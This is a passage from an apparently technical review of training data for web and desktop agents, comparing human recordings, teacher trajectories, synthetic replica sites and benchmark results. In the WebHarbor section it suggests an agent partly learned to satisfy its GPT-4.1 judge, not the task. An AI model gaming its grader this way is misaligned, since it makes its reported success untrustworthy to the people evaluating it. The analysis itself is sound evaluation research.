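The choice of judge could also bias the results towards synthetic data. Gupta and colleagues filter synthetic trajectories with the same judge that scores the WebVoyager benchmark, so a student trained on them may learn what that judge accepts. This bias is unlikely to be the main reason for the student's advantage, because the student completed nearly twice as many tasks on Online-Mind2Web, which uses a different judge.

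The thoughts seem a more promising explanation. The teacher writes each thought just before it acts, while a model that annotates a human recording has to guess why the person clicked. The small gain from rewriting BrowserForge's thoughts fits this explanation, although it could be chance. Having one model rewrite the thoughts in both of MolmoWeb's matched datasets would be a simple test.

Surprisingly, the model trained on 2,700 human trajectories beat the one trained on 28,000 by more than seven points on WebVoyager, though it did worse on Online-Mind2Web. The smaller set shares its tasks with the synthetic data, and Gupta and colleagues wrote many of their synthetic tasks with WebVoyager in mind. If this overlap explains the result, the choice of tasks mattered more on WebVoyager than having ten times as much data.

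The evidence suggests that paying people to record tasks a model can already do is a poor investment. People may still be useful for tasks where the teacher fails, but a comparison based on the teacher's own recordings can't test this.

### BrowserForge on unfamiliar websites

Tang and colleagues removed benchmark sites from BrowserForge, so their results are better evidence about new live sites. After training on about 20,000 trajectories, their smaller model gained 7.7 points on Online-Mind2Web and their larger one gained 8.7. (The paper gives the second gain as 9.33 points, but the scores it reports differ by 8.67.) Each gain alone is only just statistically significant, but pooling the two as if they were independent gives $z \approx 3.0$, which would be unlikely if the training had no effect.

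Tang and colleagues also tested both models on the saved pages of Multimodal-Mind2Web, where the smaller model gained 7.5 points on the split for new tasks, 6.4 on new sites and 2.9 on new domains. They take this as evidence that the improvement persists as the test moves further from the training data. But if their blacklist worked, BrowserForge had never visited any of the sites in the three splits. The result for new tasks is therefore more impressive than the split's name suggests, but comparing the splits can't show how the gain changes with distance from the training data.

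To check whether any large dataset would have helped as much, Tang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the same amount of other open web data:

| Training data | Steps correct on Multimodal-Mind2Web |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2% |
| Other open trajectories | 32.7% |
| BrowserForge | 41.3% |

The paper attributes the gap of nearly nine points between the two datasets to BrowserForge's variety of websites and its cleaning. However, almost two thirds of that gap exists because training on the other dataset made the model worse. Training on BrowserForge improved the model by only about three points in this comparison, or by 5.6 points using the 43.8% score from the paper's main results.

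Training data can lower a model's score for many reasons, such as failed attempts, a weaker teacher or a different format for actions. Uncleaned BrowserForge trajectories also failed to improve the model, despite coming from the same huge range of sites. So this comparison is good evidence that the choice of data matters, but not that the number of websites made the difference. A direct test would keep the number of trajectories and the cleaning fixed, vary only the number of sites, and measure success on live websites.

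### Does the gain follow a power law?

Tang and colleagues also trained the smaller model on subsets of their dataset, in which each example is one step of a trajectory. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web rose from 25.7% without training to 27.3% with 100,000 examples and 33.3% with 200,000. They describe the curve as approximately a power law and find no sign that it is levelling off.

Suppose the gain over the untrained model is $g(n) = c\,n^k$, where $n$ is the number of examples. The gain was 1.67 points at 100,000 examples and 7.67 at 200,000, so

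$$k = \frac{\ln(7.67/1.67)}{\ln 2} \approx 2.2.$$

An exponent above 1 means that each additional example improves the model more than the last. On this curve, the model would reach 61% with 400,000 examples and an impossible 187% with 800,000. The gains must therefore slow at some point, so the curve can't support a forecast far beyond the data.

The scores are also too noisy to establish the shape of the curve. They correspond to 77, 82 and 100 completed tasks, each with a standard error of about eight. A straight line from the first score to the last would pass through about 88 at the midpoint, which is well within the error of the observed 82. Even a curve with diminishing returns, in which the gain grows with the square root of $n$, would predict 93 there, which the data don't clearly rule out. Two smaller training sets add little evidence, because both of their scores must lie between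 77 and 82 if success rises throughout, as the paper reports.

The corresponding curve for Multimodal-Mind2Web has a different problem. It rises from 23.1% without training to 41.8% with 100,000 examples, and then to 54.4%. The last figure matches the trained model's score when it gets four tries at each step, but the untrained model scores 44.1% on that measure in the paper's main results. If the curve started there, the model trained on 100,000 examples would have done worse than the untrained one.

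But more data seems to help. *Fara-7B* also reports clear improvements as the number of training examples grew from 18,000 to 180,000 and then to 1.8 million. Its trajectories cover 70,000 domains and BrowserForge's come from different sites, while MolmoWeb, whose gains flattened, has only about 2,600 domains. This fits the idea that new websites keep helping after more practice on familiar ones stops helping. This explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the teams used different base models, teachers and tests.

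### What targeted data did for Fara-7B

Fara-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes them easier to compare than most agents. Fara-7B learned only by imitation, while ByteDance also gave UI-TARS extensive reinforcement learning. *Fara-7B* reports these scores:

| Benchmark | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Fara-7B |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 31.3% | 34.1% |
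| DeepShop | 11.6% | 26.2% |
| WebTailBench | 19.5% | 38.4% |

The Microsoft team built WebTailBench with the same pipeline that generated some of Fara-7B's training tasks. It has 609 tasks of types that are rare in other benchmarks, such as job applications and shopping lists. Fara-7B's lead is largest on WebTailBench and smallest on Online-Mind2Web, where it could be due to chance.

Some of the gains on targeted tasks needed little data. With fewer than 4,000 flight trajectories in its training data, Fara-7B completed 37.9% of WebTailBench's flight tasks, compared with 10.5% for UI-TARS. With a similar number of hotel trajectories, it completed 53.8% of hotel tasks, compared with 35.3% for UI-TARS. WebTailBench has only about 50 tasks of each kind, but the difference for flights is too large to be chance. Developers who know what their users want to do can probably improve an agent a lot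 with a few thousand suitable trajectories.

Fara-7B's reported success rate of 73.5% on WebVoyager is too high. Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for automated use, had people check the model's attempts and found a success rate of 62%. *Fara-7B* attributes such gaps to the automated judge and notes that the human scores were lower for every model tested.

### From Fara-7B to Fara-1.5

The next version, Fara-1.5, did much better, particularly on Online-Mind2Web. Awadallah and colleagues changed almost everything at once:

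| | Fara-7B | Fara-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| Teacher | An orchestrator directing a browsing agent | A single agent built on GPT-5.4 |
| Checks on trajectories | Three judges: one for text, one with a rubric, one for screenshots | Universal Verifier or database changes, plus judges for efficiency and for consulting the user |
| Training examples | 1.8 million | About 1.95 million |
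| Where the agent browsed | Live sites | Live and synthetic sites |
| WebVoyager | 73.5% | 86.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 34.1% | 63.4% |

The amount of data barely changed, so it is unlikely to explain the 29-point improvement on Online-Mind2Web. The larger model is not the main reason either, because the 4-billion-parameter version of Fara-1.5 scored 57.3%, far above the older 7-billion-parameter model.

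The newer base model probably accounts for some of the gain. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 22.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks without any web training, and Qwen3.5-9B completed 29.3%. If this 7.3-point difference carried over unchanged after training, it would account for about a quarter of the improvement. The base model could account for more, since a stronger model may also learn more from the same trajectories.

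The larger BrowserForge model also started from Qwen3.5-9B but reached only 38.0%, so the base model alone does not explain Fara-1.5's higher score. Fara-1.5 was trained on nearly ten times as many examples and had a much stronger teacher. But its test also allowed 100 steps instead of 30 and reran blocked tasks, and its training data may include the benchmark's websites. These differences make it impossible to tell how much of the 25-point gap comes from better trajectories.

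Awadallah and colleagues suggest that synthetic sites and better task proposals drove the improvement on Online-Mind2Web. Both explanations are plausible, but so are the stronger teacher and the stricter checks. Training the new base model on Fara-7B's old data would separate the effect of the data from that of the model, and training without the synthetic sites would show how much they contributed.

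It is also unclear how far the agent had to generalize from its training data to score 63.4%. The pipeline samples live sites according to their popularity, and Awadallah and colleagues don't report removing the benchmark sites, so the agent may have trained on some of them. The result is strong evidence that this method can train a capable small agent, but weaker evidence about how the agent performs on sites it has never visited.

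### Students and their teachers

Because the three sizes of Fara-1.5 share the same training data, they help to show what limits the student:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5-4B | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara-1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5-27B | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| Teacher (GPT-5.4) | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

The 9-billion-parameter student fails about twice as often as its teacher on both WebVoyager (13.4% against 6.6%) and Online-Mind2Web (36.6% against 16.6%). For the largest student, the ratio is about 1.6 on one benchmark and 1.7 on the other. The 9-billion-parameter student completes 93% as many tasks as its teacher on WebVoyager but only 76% as many on Online-Mind2Web. This drop seems to occur because both models fail more often on the harder benchmark, not because the teacher's skills carry over less well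 to it.

On Online-Mind2Web, replacing the smallest student with the largest closes more than half of the gap to the teacher without any new data. Part of the smallest student's gap therefore comes from its size and not from the trajectories.

Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as an approximate upper limit for this kind of imitation. MolmoWeb completed 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, already fairly close to its teacher's score of only 44.8%. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model beats that teacher by almost 19 points, probably in part because its own teacher was much better. A developer whose student is close to its teacher should probably replace the teacher or add reinforcement learning before paying for more recordings.

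### Why WebVoyager scores are so much higher

Most of these agents score far higher on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web. The following scores come from *Fara-7B*, Gupta and colleagues and Awadallah and colleagues:

| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with marked screenshots | 65.1% | 34.6% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5 with marked screenshots | 90.6% | 57.7% | 32.9 |
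| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 39.4 |
| MolmoWeb's teacher | 85.6% | 44.8% | 40.8 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 35.3% | 42.9 |
| Fara-1.5-9B | 86.6% | 63.4% | 23.2 |
| Fara-1.5's teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% | 10.0 |

Training on familiar sites is probably not the main reason for the gap, because agents without that training also have large gaps. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are general models working through a harness, have gaps of more than 30 points. MolmoWeb's gap is only two points larger than its teacher's, even though many of its training tasks imitate WebVoyager's.

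WebVoyager's easier tasks and lenient judge probably explain most of the difference between agents' scores there and on Online-Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues' search-only agent succeeded more than twice as often on WebVoyager as on Online-Mind2Web. Human graders gave Fara-7B 62% on WebVoyager, which would reduce the gap between its two scores from 39 points to 28, though human grading might also change its Online-Mind2Web score. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that MolmoWeb struggles with instructions that have many constraints or filters, and the Online-Mind2Web judge is particularly strict about filters.

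Familiarity with the sites may still account for several points. In the OpenWebVoyager experiment, the model did about equally well on familiar and new Mind2Web sites before practice, but was nine points better on the familiar ones afterwards. The same judge scored both, so the judge's leniency can't explain the difference. However, the version with extra trajectories for difficult sites did slightly better on the new sites, so the effect is uncertain. In Awadallah and colleagues' experiment, practice on replicas of four WebVoyager sites also raised a model's score on the originals by ten points.

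Comparing the two benchmarks can't show how much familiarity matters, because both include popular sites and MolmoWeb's training tasks imitate both. A better test would train one model on half of WebVoyager's 15 sites and another on the other half, then compare their scores on each group. Both models would face the same tasks and judge, so any advantage on the sites a model was trained on would come from familiarity. MolmoWeb's results with a tenth of its data suggest that about 13,000 trajectories per model would be enough.

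## Evidence from agents trained on synthetic websites

Synthetic sites make it easier to study familiarity, because the developer decides which real sites they resemble. Five of the projects that build such sites have also trained agents on them and tested the agents on live websites. All five report gains, ranging from about 7 to 23 percentage points:

| Training sites | Live test | Before | After | Test sites copied for training |
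|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-1.5's extra replicas | Four WebVoyager sites | 73.4% | 83.4% | All four |
| AutoWebWorld | Nine WebVoyager sites | 5.6% | 27.4% | One (Coursera) |
| Weblica | Online-Mind2Web | 28.6% | 39.2% | None |
| WebHarbor | WebVoyager | 60.2% | 81.2% | None |
| WebHarbor | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% | 70.4% | 123 of 147 |
| VeriEnv, with Qwen3-4B | Online-Mind2Web | 13.2% | 20.5% | Apparently some |

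It is less clear what the agents learned. An agent can score higher because it has learned where GitHub keeps its filters, because it has become better at using websites in general, or because it now writes its actions in the format the harness requires. Only better general skill would help on a site that nobody has copied.

### Practising on copies of the test sites

Awadallah and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub, recorded trajectories on them with their usual teacher, and fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B. The control was trained on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, just enough for it to work in their harness. The other copy was trained on the same data plus the replica trajectories.

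They give percentages but not the number of tasks. The percentages fit the following counts, which are therefore inferred:

| Live site | Tasks | Completed by the control | Completed after replica training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Apple | 32 | 22 | 26 |
| Hugging Face | 37 | 22 | 27 |
| GitHub | 41 | 31 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 110 | 125 |

A difference of 15 tasks in 150 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly 1 to 19 points. The agent improved on all four sites, which makes a real effect more likely. The true gain could be larger than ten points, since the lenient WebVoyager judge tends to shrink differences between agents. The gain is also encouraging because the live sites had different layouts, advertisements and slower pages.

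But the control had less training data, and none of it came from copies of the test sites. Awadallah and colleagues don't report how many replica trajectories they used. The same number of trajectories from four other synthetic sites might have produced some of the gain by giving the model more practice at browsing. The full Fara-1.5-9B model completed 89.8% of tasks on the four test sites, so its much larger training mixture helped even more, but that mixture may include data from the live sites.

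This ambiguity matters to developers who need an agent that works on any website, but hardly at all to those who need one for a particular site.

Chae and colleagues tried to rule out familiarity by excluding websites that appear in the benchmarks' test sets. However, their examples of copied sites include CarMax, CVS and Eventbrite, and *WebHarbor* lists all three among the Online-Mind2Web sites. They may have left these copies out of training, but the 39 sites they report dropping all had technical failures.

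Two small text-only models attempted tasks on VeriEnv's sites and then trained on the attempts that passed the automatic checks. Of the 220 Online-Mind2Web tasks that weren't blocked, Qwen3-4B completed 29 before training and 45 after, and Llama-3.2-3B completed 25 before and 54 after. These counts may be slightly off, because the scores by difficulty level are consistent only with a total of 185 tasks. The gains are probably real, even though VeriEnv's checks were correct on only about three quarters of tasks.

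They also trained both models on the Agent Data Protocol, a collection of existing agent datasets converted to a single format. The Llama model then completed 53 tasks, one fewer than with VeriEnv, while the Qwen model completed 25, fewer than without training. Chae and colleagues attribute the Llama result to the collection's overlap with the benchmark, since it includes Mind2Web. They say the mixture of formats made it harder for the Qwen model to write coherent thoughts and valid actions.

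### How much is learning the action format?

AutoWebWorld's gain of 22 points is among the largest, and site familiarity can't explain much of it. Only one of the nine test sites, Coursera, had an imitation in the training data. The model improved on all nine, and leaving Coursera out would barely change the average. (The nine scores for the untrained model average 5.3%, so the reported 5.6% may be a typing error.)

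A better explanation for much of the gain is that the untrained model could hardly operate the harness, in which even Gemini 3 Pro completed only 5.5% of tasks. The same untrained student, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, completed 22.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in Tang and colleagues' tests, while the trained version completed only 14.0% of the tasks that Wu and colleagues used from that benchmark. Wu and colleagues' 15-step limit and choice of judge may explain part of the lower score, but the harness seems to have mattered at least as much as the training.

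The reward also fits this explanation. Wu and colleagues train with GRPO on single recorded steps, and the student can earn three points for each:

- one for choosing the right type of action, such as clicking or typing
- one for clicking inside the right element
- one for writing the thought and action in the required format

For actions other than clicking and hovering, the student gets the second point automatically if the action type is right. For example, if the recorded step is to type "large blue T-shirt" into a search box, a student that types "garden hose" still gets all three points. The reward therefore teaches the student when to type and where to click, but not what to search for. A student that learns only the format already gets a third of the maximum reward.

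Wu and colleagues also trained the model on different amounts of data, keeping the mixture at one part grounding to four parts navigation:

| Training examples | WebVoyager, nine sites | Online-Mind2Web, stable sites |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| 1,024 | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| 16,253 | 27.4% | 14.0% |

More than half of the improvement on WebVoyager occurs as the training set grows from 8 to 256 examples. Those 256 examples include only about 200 navigation steps, or roughly 20 trajectories. Wu and colleagues report one pass through the data with 256 examples per update, so if the smaller runs used the same settings, the 256-example run updated the model's weights only once. One update might be enough to correct the model's output format, but it seems far too little to teach the model much about websites.

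The gain between 1,024 and 16,253 training examples is better evidence that the model learned to browse, because it had presumably mastered the format by 1,024. With the larger set, it completed about 30 more tasks on WebVoyager, more than chance would normally explain, and ten more on Online-Mind2Web. Better clicking probably isn't the main reason, since the trained model improved by only 1.3 points on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding elements in screenshots, and by 4.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder version. A cautious estimate of how much AutoWebWorld improved the model's ability to use websites is therefore closer to 8 points than to 22.

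Wu and colleagues describe their results as a clear scaling law and fit a polynomial to each curve. But a cubic polynomial can pass through any four data points exactly, so a close fit is no evidence for the shape of the curve. A straight line on a logarithmic scale also fits the WebVoyager scores well, with a gain of about seven percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued, 160,000 examples would bring the model to about 35%. More data seems to help, but four data points are too few to tell how long the gains will continue.

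Some of VeriEnv's gains may also come from learning the output format. Chae and colleagues themselves suggest that successful trajectories give the model a consistent pattern for writing thoughts and actions. This explanation applies less to Weblica, because its 8-billion-parameter model completed 56.9% of tasks on held-out synthetic sites before Weblica's training, so it could clearly already operate the harness.

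### Invented pages against recorded ones

Kar and colleagues have the most consistent evidence that practice on invented sites helps on live ones. They tested models of three sizes on three live benchmarks, with three runs of each:

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.3% → 24.1% | 3.3% → 18.0% | 8.2% → 17.0% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% → 35.2% | 17.1% → 27.8% | 16.0% → 23.8% |
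| 8 billion | 28.6% → 39.2% | 24.1% → 34.2% | 21.8% → 33.5% |

All nine gains are between 7.8 and 14.7 points, so luck on a particular benchmark is an unlikely explanation. The largest model gained 13.7 points on synthetic sites it hadn't trained on and 10 to 12 points on the live benchmarks. The difference is small, so most of what it learned on the synthetic sites seems to be useful on real ones. Its score for finding elements on ScreenSpot-v2 rose only from 94.0% to 94.5%, which supports Kar and colleagues' view that it became better at navigation and not at clicking.

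The skills for the invented sites were chosen by studying attempts at the Online-Mind2Web tasks, which may have improved results on that benchmark. But the 8-billion-parameter model gained about as much on both DeepShop and WebTailBench, which were not used to choose the skills. The overlap between training and testing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the gains.

A more serious problem is that part of the training used real websites. Before reinforcement learning (RL), the models trained on 51,700 successful trajectories that a larger Qwen model had recorded, apparently on live sites. Kar and colleagues report that RL added more than this first stage did for every model size, so it contributed at least 5.3 points of the largest model's 10.6-point gain on Online-Mind2Web. The lower figure is a safer estimate of what practice without live sites can add.

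They also compared the two kinds of training site during RL, using 10,000 tasks from each:

| RL training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 28.6% | 24.1% | 21.8% |
| Recorded real sites | 35.3% | 35.8% | 30.2% |
| Generated sites | 39.2% | 34.2% | 33.5% |

The scores for generated sites are identical to those for the finished model, Weblica-8B. Weblica-8B therefore seems to have been trained only on generated sites, although Kar and colleagues describe a training set drawn equally from both. They also report that mixing the two brought no further improvement in early attempts.

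The generated sites were at least as useful for training as recordings of real ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the recordings also gave the student less room to explore. On a generated site, the student can leave the expected path, fill in a form, make a mistake and correct it, and this freedom may matter more than how the pages look. The recorded sites led by 1.6 points on DeepShop, which suggests that the student can learn things from real shops that it can't learn from generated ones, but the difference is too small to rely on.

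### Replicas against live websites as a place to practise

*WebHarbor* compares synthetic practice with practice on live sites, whereas the comparisons so far only show whether synthetic practice is better than none. Its agent starts from the same fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model as OpenWebRL and uses the same method, harness and GPT-4.1 reward. OpenWebRL trained on 2,102 tasks across 704 live sites, while the WebHarbor agent trained on 2,288 tasks across 123 replicas.

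| Test | What decides success | Before RL | RL on live sites | RL on replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Judge | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Judge | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebHarbor's test tasks | Judge | 35.5% | 25.7% | 41.5% |
| WebHarbor's test tasks | Programs | 29.1% | 19.7% | 30.0% |
| WebArena | Programs | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

The agent trained on replicas scores higher on both live benchmarks, and familiarity with the test sites doesn't seem to explain its lead. The training set included replicas of 123 of the 147 sites that the team counts in Online-Mind2Web, though not the benchmark's own tasks. It included no replicas of WebVoyager's 15 sites. If familiarity were the main advantage, the lead should be larger on Online-Mind2Web, but it is 3.4 points there and 7.1 on WebVoyager.

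However, the two agents' scores are not directly comparable. The WebHarbor team took OpenWebRL's live results from the earlier paper but excluded invalid attempts, such as those that met a CAPTCHA, from its own results. Problems with the site or browser caused 51 of the 100 failed OpenWebRL attempts that Yang and colleagues examined. Their scores probably count at least some of these as failures. If such problems caused the same share of all OpenWebRL's failures on Online-Mind2Web, excluding the affected tasks would raise its score from 67.0% to about 81%, well above the WebHarbor agent's 70.4%. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the different treatment of invalid attempts could reverse the ranking.

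A fairer comparison uses only the information-seeking tasks in Online-Mind2Web that were valid for all three agents. On these, the agent trained on replicas beat the shared starting model by 15.1 points, which is less than the 23.4 points in the table but still a substantial gain on live sites. *WebHarbor* doesn't report the corresponding lead over OpenWebRL, which we would need to judge whether training on replicas is better than training on live sites.

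Another reason for doubt is that RL on replicas added little on the program-checked tests: 0.9 points on WebHarbor's own test tasks (about three tasks out of 306) and 2.7 points on WebArena (about six out of 226). Either gain could easily be chance, even though these tests resemble the training sites more than live websites do. The agent's statistically significant lead over OpenWebRL on both tests comes mostly from OpenWebRL getting worse.

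The kind of task may be one reason. Live benchmarks consist mainly of lookups, while a third of WebHarbor's tasks change stored data, and RL may have helped more with finding and reporting facts than with making such changes. OpenWebRL may have done worse because its live training tasks gave it little practice logging in or changing stored data.

The other reason may be that the agent learned what its judge accepts, because GPT-4.1 both supplied the reward during training and scored the WebVoyager attempts. On WebHarbor's test tasks, a different judge passed 6.4 percentage points more of the starting model's attempts than the programs did. After RL on replicas, that gap was 11.5 points. The programs can be too strict, but they were the same in both cases, so the wider gap is some evidence that the agent learned to satisfy model judges. This can't explain the whole improvement on live sites,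 since the agent also improved on Online-Mind2Web, which used yet another judge.

Practice on replicas is probably a reasonable substitute for practice on live sites. The evidence doesn't show that it is better, and the team trained only one model. Even if the two worked equally well, replicas would often be preferable for the practical reasons that led developers to build them.

### From one synthetic environment to another

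Tests on other synthetic sites can't show how an agent copes with advertisements or blocks, but they remove much of the uncertainty about judges and outdated tasks. Chae and colleagues tested their models on WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena. Its five sites were not part of their main training, so familiarity isn't a problem here. The percentages correspond to 165 tasks:

| Training data | Completed by Qwen3-4B | Completed by Llama-3.2-3B |
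|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 5 |
| *Synatra* | 6 | 10 |
| Agent Data Protocol | 10 | 15 |
| VeriEnv | 23 | 21 |

The Llama model's gain is too large to be chance, but the Qwen model's gain of ten tasks is less certain. Both models still fail more than 85% of the tasks. The training transfers, but the models started from a very low success rate, and learning to write valid actions may again account for much of the improvement.

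In a separate experiment, Chae and colleagues copied individual WebArena sites and let an agent practise repeatedly on each copy before testing it on the original. Success rose over successive rounds, and by more than with PAE, an earlier method in which the agent practises on the test sites themselves and a vision-language model judges the results. This suggests that reliable checks can make up for imperfect copies. But the two methods differ in tasks, sites and rewards, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the larger gain.

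Transfer from public websites to synthetic ones seems weak. Awadallah and colleagues tested Fara-7B, which had trained only on public websites, on new tasks from their six synthetic services. It completed 18.8% of the tasks overall, 16.4% of the email tasks and 11.6% of the calendar tasks. Fara-1.5-9B, which had trained on those services, completed 71.8% overall, not far below its teacher's 79.4%.

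The 53-point difference overstates the value of the synthetic sites, because Fara-1.5 also has a newer base model and better live data. Fara-7B's developers had trained it to stop before irreversible actions, which is a serious handicap when the task is to send an email. Still, training on public websites didn't prepare Fara-7B for these services.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

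The split test for measuring familiarity with recorded sites would also work with replicas. One model would train on replicas of half the test sites (group A) and another on replicas of the rest (group B). With a control model that has learned only the action format, the test could also measure general skill.

Write $s_{AB}$ for the success rate of the model trained on A's replicas when it is tested on B's originals, and so on for the other pairs. Let $s_0$ be the control's average over the two groups. Then the effect of familiarity is

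$$F = \frac{(s_{AA} - s_{BA}) + (s_{BB} - s_{AB})}{2},$$

and the gain that carries over to other sites is

$$G = \frac{s_{AB} + s_{BA}}{2} - s_0.$$

Suppose the control completes 73% of tasks and each model completes 83% on the sites its own replicas were copied from. These figures are close to the result of Awadallah and colleagues. If the models complete 80% on the other group, then $G$ is 7 points and $F$ is 3, so most of the gain is general skill. If they complete only 74% there, $G$ is 1 and $F$ is 9, so most of the gain is specific to the sites whose replicas they trained on.

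With only 150 tasks, the standard error of $F$ would be almost five points, too large to distinguish these two cases reliably. With all 643 WebVoyager tasks, it would be about two points. WebHarbor already includes the necessary replicas, so the main remaining work would be training and testing the models.

The role of the action format is simpler to measure. Wu and colleagues could report how many of the untrained model's actions their harness could execute. They could also train a model with rewards only for correct formatting and compare its success rate with that of the fully trained model. If the format-only model reached about 17%, that would confirm that the large early gain had little to do with websites.

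None of the five projects has compared agents trained on matched trajectories from a live site and its replica. This comparison would show what is lost by using artificial pages and how many replica trajectories are as useful as one live trajectory. The developer would have the same teacher attempt the same tasks on both sites, and keep only the tasks it completed on both. One student would then train on the live trajectories and another on the replica trajectories. Allrecipes and GitHub would suit this test because agents can do many tasks there without logging in.

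Comparing WebHarbor and OpenWebRL would not require new training. It would require running both agents and their shared starting model on the live benchmarks during the same week, with several attempts per task and the same method of counting blocked attempts. Human raters should score at least a sample of the attempts, because both agents learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts.

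## Desktop software: what changes and what carries over

The agents covered so far work inside a browser. A desktop agent uses the same loop of screenshot, thought and action to operate any program on a computer, such as a spreadsheet or a code editor. Training on websites seems to make a model slightly better at finding things on a desktop screen. There is less evidence that the ability to finish long tasks transfers in either direction, partly because most desktop datasets and benchmarks also include browser tasks.

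### How desktop tasks differ

Suppose a librarian asks an agent to add up the Eastgate branch's March loans in a spreadsheet and put the total in a letter. The agent has to work through the menus of two programs, usually from screenshots alone, because there is no web address that leads straight to the right place and no HTML to read.

Desktop software also requires more kinds of action. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an open project for training desktop agents, lists 12, including dragging, double and triple clicks, and key combinations. Keyboard shortcuts can make a task much shorter. Reopening a closed browser tab takes one step with Ctrl+Shift+T but many through the history menu, and the OpenCUA agent sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes the menu.

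Desktop results are easier to check. For example, a program can open a saved letter and look for the right total. The agent normally works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a developer can restore to a saved state.

These resets and checks can still go wrong. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) found that WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of Windows tasks, didn't restore the machine between tasks, so one task could affect the next. Between 10% and 30% of tasks started in a faulty state, for example because a program hadn't launched. One check gave full marks to agents that deleted the entire browsing history when the user wanted to delete only the YouTube history. He, Jin and Liu fixed these problems in WindowsAgentArena-V2, a new version with 141 tasks.

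### OSWorld

The main desktop benchmark, OSWorld, has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use office programs, a code editor, a web browser and combinations of these. Each task has its own setup and its own program for checking the result. In July 2025 its developers released OSWorld-Verified, which fixes outdated tasks, faulty checks and ambiguous instructions.

Low scores on OSWorld can be misleading. He et al. count 30 impossible tasks in the benchmark, such as requests for a feature that no longer exists, and an agent gets credit for these by declaring failure. An agent that gave up on every task would score 8.1%. In their tests, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 11.1%, but 26 of its 41 successes came from giving up on impossible tasks. The same model scored only 5.0% on OSWorld-Verified in the OpenCUA tests, and much of the difference may come from how often it gave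 up.

The best scores are now far higher. In May 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, listed these results on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 73.1% |
| CUA-Gym-A17B (open) | 72.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B (open, 2025) | 45.0% |

Newer proprietary models have come out since then, so the best scores in late 2026 are probably higher. In July, *SCALECUA* (2026) reported 68.7% on OSWorld and called this a record for open-source agents, although two open models in the table score higher on the repaired version of the benchmark. *RecreationWorld* (2026) cites a successor benchmark, OSWorld 2.0.

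### Human recordings with a model's additions

OpenCUA starts from recordings of people using their own computers. The dataset has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps. One task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, which the pipeline turns into a trajectory:

1. A program merges the raw events into actions. For example, it joins key presses into text and treats Ctrl+C as a single action.
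2. For each click, the program takes a video frame from before the mouse began to move. In a later frame the cursor might already be on the button, which would give away the answer.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares the screen before and after each action and flags mistakes. The student doesn't train on the flagged steps, but later thoughts can refer to them.
4. The same model writes a thought for each remaining step.

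Including thoughts in the training data makes a large difference. A model trained only on screenshots and actions completed 4.4% of OSWorld tasks, a lower score than giving up on every task would earn. In a separate comparison on about 17,000 recordings, thoughts that reflect on earlier mistakes raised success from 11.5% to 15.3%. The largest model, OpenCUA-72B, reached 45.0%, up from 5.0% for its base model. However, Wang and colleagues also trained it on 8,000 trajectories from an agent built on OpenAI's o3, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to human recordings.

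He and colleagues needed far fewer recordings for their agent, PC Agent-E. Two people recorded 312 Windows tasks in a day. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then received each recorded screen and proposed nine other actions that might also work there. The pipeline never carries out these alternatives, so it took only three hours, compared with about 900 for having Claude attempt the tasks in virtual machines. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B on different versions of the data:

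| Training data | WindowsAgentArena-V2 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human recordings | 17.2% |
| 3,120 of Claude's own attempts | 26.2% |
| Human recordings with Claude's alternatives | 36.0% |

Training on the human recordings alone added about three tasks, which fits MolmoWeb's finding that a student model learns more from a model's trajectories than from a person's. Training on the alternatives beat training on Claude's own attempts by 14 tasks, a difference that chance would produce about 7% of the time. The comparison may also be unfair, because He and colleagues don't report removing Claude's failed attempts. Claude itself completed only 32.6% of the benchmark, so the training data from its attempts may have included many failures.

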